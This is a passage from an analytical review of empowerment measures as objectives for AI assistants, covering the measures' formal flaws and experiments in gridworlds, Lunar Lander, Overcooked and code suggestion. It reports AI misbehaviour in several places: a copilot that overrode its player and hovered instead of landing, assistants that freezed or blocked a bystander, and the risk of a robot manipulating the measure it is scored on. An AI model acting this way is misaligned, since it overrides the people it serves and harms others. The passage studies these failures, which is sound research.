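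With four goals and a success rate P of 90%, the measure is 1.37 bits if one goal comes true on average and 0.53 bits if two do. It is still 0.42 bits if people never attain the goal they pursue but one of the others always comes true, so a high value is a good sign only when P is above the chance rate. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues recommend the measure for monitoring but warn against training a system on it, because rewarding a system on its own measurement would corrupt the measurement.

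### How often the measures agree

To see how the measures compare in less contrived situations, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues simulated 50,000 random states, 50 in each of 1,000 worlds. In every state, a person chose among eight actions, each with randomly drawn probabilities of leading to five outcomes. Every outcome was a goal, and the person always took the action most likely to achieve it. The averages were:

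| Quantity | Mean (bits) |
|---|---|
| Empowerment (capacity) | 0.585 |
| Realised influence | 0.497 |
| Goal revelation | 0.497 |
| Floor from individual power | 0.274 |

Goal revelation was 85% of empowerment. The observer began with 2.32 bits of uncertainty about the goal. Of this, 1.69 bits remained because outcomes were noisy, and 0.14 bits because two goals sometimes had the same best action.

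The same state had the highest empowerment and the highest goal revelation in 57.8% of the worlds. Two random picks from 50 states would match only 2% of the time, so Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate the agreement when they compare it to a coin flip. The state with the highest revelation was on average at the 98th percentile for empowerment, so most disagreements were between states that ranked near the top on both measures.

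Within a world, empowerment's rank correlation with the floor averaged 0.58, lower than its average of 0.75 with revelation. In this simulation the floor always ranks states in the same order as individual power, so 0.58 is also the average correlation between empowerment and individual power. The correlation between empowerment and revelation fell as the worlds grew, from 0.86 with three outcomes and four actions to 0.70 with eight outcomes and twelve actions.

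The simulation leaves out useless switches and scrambled interfaces, the two things that separate the measures most, because every outcome is a goal and the person knows which action works best for each one. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that adding either could reduce the corresponding agreement to zero. The figures are therefore close to a best case for using empowerment as a substitute for attainment.

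### Counting goals instead of options

Individual power is also open to Sen's complaint, because of its neutrality axiom. If a person can attain each goal for sure, a set of three wonderful goals and a set of three awful ones both score log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Adding a fourth awful goal raises the second set's score to 2 bits. When every goal is certain to be attainable, individual power therefore ranks sets of goals by size, as the cardinality ranking does with sets of options.

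Harmful goals can enter the count because every state, including death, must belong to some goal. If one of the goals is "being dead", a person with three safe goals and a reliable means of suicide has 2 bits. Taking the means away lowers the score to 1.58 bits, exactly as it lowers one-step empowerment. A designer could avoid this by including a single broad goal that contains every state, so that death need not be a separate goal and would add nothing to the score. But if "being dead" is a separate goal, under neutrality it counts as much as any other goal.

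Heitzig and Potham expect that a robot that values people's future power would provide dangerous means only if it thought the person would very probably not come to harm, and that it would be even more reluctant if the person could use them against others. This is the argument from longer horizons, and it has the same gap. A painful shock that leaves a person's abilities intact does not reduce their future power, so if receiving a shock is one of the goals, being able to receive one raises the score.

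Broad goals create a problem that neither counting nor empowerment has. Suppose someone is locked in a warm room with a window, and the goal family consists of being indoors, being warm and seeing daylight. All three goals already hold, so the person has log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits, of individual power without having any choice. Heitzig and Potham suggested in 2025 that each course of events should satisfy exactly one goal, which would prevent this. The second floor of Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also correctly gives zero here, because the goals would come true whatever the person was pursuing.

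O'Neill's worry about listing liberties applies to goals too. If someone can eat fruit or read a book with certainty, these two goals give 1 bit. If the goal family lists ten kinds of fruit separately, all of them available, there are eleven goals and 3.46 bits. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals come in many more variations than others, and that this leaves room for error and manipulation. They consider deriving the goals automatically from the model of the world, by treating every possible course of events as a goal. In the hall, with three steps and nothing further happening once the person enters a room, the free switches would then score 9.19 bits and the unlocked doors 4 bits. The designer would no longer have discretion over the list, but the useless switches would again score higher than the doors.

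Heitzig and Potham give several reasons for staying neutral. People's goals change, observers can't reliably infer them from behaviour, and predictions of them are always uncertain. Judging which goals matter would require a deeper understanding of meaning than working out which states a person can reach, and they note that a list of fundamental capabilities is hard to compile. A broad goal family also requires only general statistics about what people want, so the system doesn't have to collect data about individuals. Their working hypothesis is that a system could be safe and useful without any information about people's actual goals.

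These are good reasons not to guess what one particular person wants today, but weaker reasons for giving the goal of dying the same weight as the goal of eating lunch. The general statistics that could supply the list of goals could also show how rarely people hold each one. Heitzig and Potham mention replacing the plain sum with an average weighted by how likely each goal is. A lethal goal that hardly anyone holds would then add almost nothing to the score. However, the measure would no longer be neutral between goals, and somebody would have to estimate the probabilities, as with Arrow's measure.

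Ruiz-Serra and colleagues drop the requirement that the goals cover every state, so a designer can leave death off the list. They warn that a robot told to maximise individual power could manipulate the choice of goals, and they don't present this measure as a safe objective for an AI system.

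## What happened when assistants were built to increase a person's empowerment?

Since 2020, researchers have trained assistants to increase a person's empowerment, first in small simulated worlds and later in software that suggests code. Channel capacity is slow to calculate in all but the simplest worlds, so researchers trained most of these assistants to increase a substitute that is faster to calculate. What we can learn about empowerment from each experiment depends on which substitute it used and whether the known flaws could appear in its task.

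### Helping without guessing the goal

An assistant usually infers a person's goal from their actions and then helps with it, but a wrong guess can leave the person worse off. In *AvE* ("assistance via empowerment"), Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) proposed increasing the person's empowerment instead.

In their first test, a simulated person walked towards a goal on a grid, but heavy blocks stood in the way. Only the assistant could move the blocks, and it couldn't see the goal. It scored each situation by simulating 1,000 sequences of moves and taking the logarithm of the number of distinct end states, which amounts to counting options. Du and colleagues ran 100 trials with randomly placed goals. When the person started in the centre with a block on each side, the results were:

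| Assistant | Person reached the goal | Average steps when successful |
|---|---|---|
| Infers the goal from two candidates, one correct | 100% | 2.57 |
| Infers the goal from two candidates, both wrong | 55% | 3.30 |
| Infers the goal, with every cell a candidate | 50% | 2.27 |
| Raises empowerment | 100% | 4.80 |
| Knows the goal | 100% | 1.91 |

The goal-inference assistant failed when it put a block on the person's true goal. The person then waited beside the block, which gave the assistant no further clues about the goal, so it never moved the block. The empowerment assistant avoided this problem, but when goal inference had a short and correct list of candidate goals, it was just as reliable and nearly twice as fast.

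This experiment could not have revealed the main fault of counting. Any open cell might be the goal, so the person might want any position that the assistant made reachable.

### A copilot that would not land

Du and colleagues then tested 20 people on Lunar Lander, a game in which the player fires thrusters to land a spacecraft between two flags. Each participant played 50 rounds with each of two copilot programs, without knowing how the programs differed. Both copilots could override the player's commands, and both saw the last 20 commands but not the flags. One received a reward only for successful landings, and the other also received an empowerment bonus. On average, participants landed in 17% of rounds with the first copilot and 33% with the second.

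The bonus was the variance of the lander's final positions in ten simulated flights with random commands. Variance measures how far apart the outcomes are, not how many there are. If a lander can end up at 0 or 10 metres with equal probability, the variance is 25. If it can end up at any whole number of metres from 0 to 10, the variance falls to 10, although empowerment rises from 1 bit to 3.46. Adding moderate opinions did not raise the measures based on range, and it would lower the variance. Random gusts of wind can also raise the variance, because they spread the final positions without giving anyone more control. Du and colleagues acknowledge that their substitute for empowerment assumes similar noise in every state.

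The bonus also depended on the state of the lander, not on who was steering it, so a copilot that ignored the player could have earned just as much. The higher success rate therefore doesn't show that players had more control. Players rated their control higher with the bonus (4.7 against 3.6 on a seven-point scale), but the difference was not significant after correction for the number of questions. In the clearest survey result, players said the second copilot made parts of the task easier.

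But when the bonus had too much weight, the copilot overrode the player and hovered, because landing would have ended the flight and closed off every other option. Du and colleagues tried weights from 0.00001 to 10 and got the best results with 0.001. The copilot helped people land because its main reward was for landing.

### A bound on a person's reward

Myers, Ellis and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards*, trained an assistant on effective empowerment, which depends on what the person actually does. They estimated it with neural networks and tested the assistant in Overcooked, a cooperative cooking game. The "person" was a program trained to imitate human players. The average rewards were:

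| Kitchen | Effective empowerment | Inferring the person's reward | Du and colleagues' method | Random assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric advantages | 72.0 | 60.3 | 36.7 | 59.4 |
| Coordination ring | 8.4 | 6.0 | 5.7 | 6.0 |
| Cramped room | 91.3 | 39.2 | 5.1 | 69.3 |

The new method performed best in every kitchen, but the two older methods did only about as well as a random assistant, or worse. In the ring-shaped kitchen, its assistant waited for the person to put an onion in an empty pot and then added a second onion to that pot, even though another pot was nearly full. It followed the person's lead because this gave the person's action more effect.

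The only goal in Overcooked is to serve dishes, and the imitated player pursued it, so increasing the effect of that player's actions was likely to help. A kitchen with gadgets that players enjoyed using but that didn't help serve dishes would have been a harder test.

Myers and colleagues also proved a connection between empowerment and reward:

√E ≤ (β/e) J

Here E is the person's effective empowerment in natural-logarithm units, added up over time with less weight on later steps. J is the reward the person can expect, on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over all the goals they might have. β measures how reliably the person chooses better actions over worse ones, and e is about 2.718. If E equals 1 bit, or 0.69 natural units, and β is 10, the expected reward is at least 0.23. If β is 20, that minimum falls to 0.11. The guaranteed minimum is lower for more reliable choosers with the same empowerment,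 so the formula doesn't predict how much reward a person will actually get.

The theorem assumes a very long horizon and that the person can reach every state given unlimited time. The proof uses the second assumption to treat the distant future as independent of the person's present situation. But this assumption excludes death and other irreversible changes, which are among the harms that matter most.

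The third assumption is that all reward functions are equally likely, meaning that a fixed total of reward is divided among the states and every division has the same probability. Every preference order over the states is then equally likely too, which is the condition under which Arrow's measure reduces to counting options.

We can calculate the result for a simple case. Suppose there are n states, and a person can go to any of k of them and stay there. On average, the best of the k states holds this share of the total reward:

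(1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/k) / n

The share depends only on k, the number of available states. It is 1/n for one state, 1.5/n for two, 2.08/n for four and 2.72/n for eight. As k grows, each doubling adds close to 0.69/n, so each extra bit of empowerment adds nearly the same amount. Under this assumption, counting ranks the sets correctly, and the logarithm of the count is close to the right scale. The link between empowerment and reward therefore relies on the premise about preferences that critics of counting reject.

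### When people's goals are few and similar

Suppose a house has 100 places a person could be, and nearly everyone wants to reach the kitchen, the bed or the front door. An assistant can clear the way either to those three places or to 16 corners of the attic. If all reward functions are equally likely, clearing the way to the attic is worth 0.034 and clearing the way to the three useful places is worth 0.018, even though access to the attic is worth almost nothing to the people who live there.

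Myers and colleagues note that other distributions of reward would require a correction term favouring states that people are more likely to value. Somebody would then have to estimate what people want, which the method was meant to avoid. The same limit applies when Song and colleagues cite the bound to connect empowerment with the abilities of language-model agents.

Effective empowerment offers some protection that the bound does not. If nobody goes to the attic, people's actions carry no information about which corner of it they will be in, so the assistant gets no credit for clearing it. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues' result about useless switches concerns channel capacity, though they say it applies to this whole line of work. The person's realised influence over the free switches was zero, so an assistant trained on effective empowerment would unlock the doors.

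The protection weakens if people flip switches out of boredom, because effective empowerment counts whatever they do. Effective empowerment also has a drawback when goals are very similar. Like Suppes's entropy, it is zero if everyone always makes the same choice, so the assistant would have no reason to unblock a front door that everyone uses. The bound then guarantees only that the person's reward is at least zero.

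Mutual information also did not reveal the swapped wires in the heating control. According to Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, Siddharth Reddy, Sergey Levine and Anca Dragan noticed the same problem with shuffled keys on an assistive interface. Reddy and his co-authors added a second term to their objective to favour interfaces through which people give consistent commands. This helps if confused users give noisier commands. Neither Du's group nor Myers's group reported a test with shuffled controls.

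Myers and colleagues warn that empowerment can conflict with a person's aims. A family that has a child has fewer choices of where to go on holiday, but few people would want an assistant to discourage them from having children for that reason. The copilot that would not land showed the same conflict.

### The cost to bystanders

All these experiments involved one person and one assistant. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (Yang, Cakmak and colleagues, 2026) added a bystander whom the assistant was not instructed to help. The user, bystander and assistant shared 5-by-5 grids with walls and movable boxes. The user and the bystander each earned a point for reaching their own goal, which then reappeared elsewhere.

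An assistant disempowered the bystander if the bystander's empowerment over an episode was lower than with an assistant that acted at random. To estimate empowerment, Yang and colleagues simulated each possible first move, had everyone move at random for the rest of a three-step horizon, and recorded where the person ended up. They gave all the first moves equal probability instead of searching for the probabilities that would maximize the estimate. Because they recorded only the person's own position, the measure could detect blocked paths but not, for example, the loss of the ability to move boxes. For the same reason, useless switches could not raise the score.

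They generated 400 layouts, 100 for each of four kinds of assistant, and trained one version to raise the user's empowerment and another to help with the user's inferred goal. The table shows how often each version disempowered the bystander:

| What the assistant could do | Raising empowerment | Inferring the goal |
|---|---|---|
| Push nearby boxes | 43% | 49% |
| Push or pull nearby boxes | 56% | 61% |
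| Move any box from a distance | 31% | 58% |
| Move any box and freeze the bystander | 27% | 96% |

The two objectives differed significantly only in the last two rows. Yang and colleagues suggest that an assistant that can move any box has more ways to empower the user without getting in the bystander's way. They also suggest that the goal-inferring assistant treated the bystander's movements as interference and used freezing to stop them. The empowerment assistant had less reason to, because its calculations already assumed that the bystander would move at random. Its low rate in the last row may therefore be partly due to the estimation method.

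Helping the user harmed the bystander mainly where space was tight. In the layouts where the bystander lost the most, an assistant that could only push boxes pushed them towards the bystander's goal and then stood on the goal. An assistant that could also pull boxes arranged them into a narrow passage and stayed inside it. In a third layout, the bystander started behind a box in a corner, and the assistant left the box there because moving it would not have benefited the user.

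In the third case, an assistant that leaves the bystander alone counts as disempowering them, because it is compared with a random assistant that sometimes frees the bystander by luck. Compared with having no assistant, the bystander has lost nothing. The layouts also weren't typical of shared spaces, because the generator placed boxes to hem the user in. The percentages show that the problem can arise easily, but they don't predict how often it would arise in a home or an office.

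Yang and colleagues then tried a joint objective, the equally weighted sum of the user's and the bystander's empowerment. They tested it on 110 other layouts, in which people had to pick up a key before entering their goal. An assistant that raised only the user's empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In 52% of those 106 layouts, the bystander had more empowerment under the joint objective than with that assistant, and in the rest there was no significant difference. Across the 106 layouts, the joint objective significantly increased the bystander's reward and significantly reduced the user's.

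The joint objective requires the assistant to know what every bystander can do, which gets harder with more bystanders. Someone also has to choose its weights. Yang and colleagues did not test a rule that gives priority to whoever has less power, such as the one Heitzig and Potham propose.

This study directly tested the fourth fault of counting. One person's empowerment depends on what other people do, but an assistant that maximises it has no incentive to protect those people.

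### Assistants that suggest code

*Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (Ellis, Myers and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models that suggest code while a programmer types. Such assistants often write too much, and the programmer then has to find and fix what they guessed wrong. Ellis and colleagues wanted an assistant to write the obvious code and stop when the programmer had a real decision to make.

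Their method uses the predictability of the next piece of text as a stand-in for the programmer's empowerment, which it never calculates. They cut finished programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how likely the text after each cut was. They then trained the assistant to produce the longest continuation whose total probability stayed above a threshold. For example, if the threshold is 80% and the next three words have probabilities of 95%, 90% and 90%, the first two together have a probability of 85.5% and all three have about 77%. The assistant therefore learns to write two words and stop.

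The effective empowerment of typing the next word is the mutual information between that word and the later text, which can't exceed the word's entropy. Ellis and colleagues estimate that entropy from a single example, the word that actually came next. If the entropy is low, the programmer loses little influence over the later text by letting the assistant type the word.

An unpredictable word may not matter. If a programmer is equally likely to call a variable "total" or "result", the choice has 1 bit of entropy, the same as a choice between two equally likely algorithms. Exact mutual information would also count the name, because it appears again later in the program. The method therefore still has the fault of counting trivial variants, and an assistant trained this way may stop for a variable name as readily as for a design decision.

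Ellis and colleagues first tested the assistants on 554 competition problems, with the language model Gemma 3 simulating the programmer. Gemma 3's success rate was on average 192% higher with assistants trained by their method than with assistants given ordinary training on the next stretch of text. Gemma 3 had also written the programs used for training, which may have made its choices easier to predict, but the method still outperformed ordinary training when a different model simulated the programmer.

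They then ran a study with 18 people, in which neither the participants nor the researcher knew which assistant was which. Each participant worked on one of two problems, for 25 minutes alone and then for 15 minutes with each assistant. The alternative was the same language model without the extra training, limited to short suggestions. The threshold was much looser than in the simulation, at about 6% instead of 80%. The results were:

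| Measure | Trained assistant | Untrained assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Participants who would rather use it | 78% | 22% |
| Suggestions per participant | 208 | 333 |
| Characters per suggestion | 43.6 | 82.2 |
| Share of suggestions accepted | 8.08% | 6.18% |
| Characters later deleted per accepted suggestion | 9.56 | 12.91 |

Fourteen of the 18 participants preferred the trained assistant, which would happen about 1.5% of the time if people had no preference. They didn't find its suggestions significantly more relevant. Judging from the averages, each participant accepted about 17 of its suggestions, compared with about 21 from the untrained assistant. People seem to have liked being interrupted less. An assistant trained only to make fewer and shorter suggestions might have pleased them just as much, but the study with people did not include one.

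The study also didn't measure whether participants had more control over their programs, and their preferences are poor evidence of that. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), which examined real conversations with chatbots, found that users gave higher approval ratings to interactions with more potential to disempower them.
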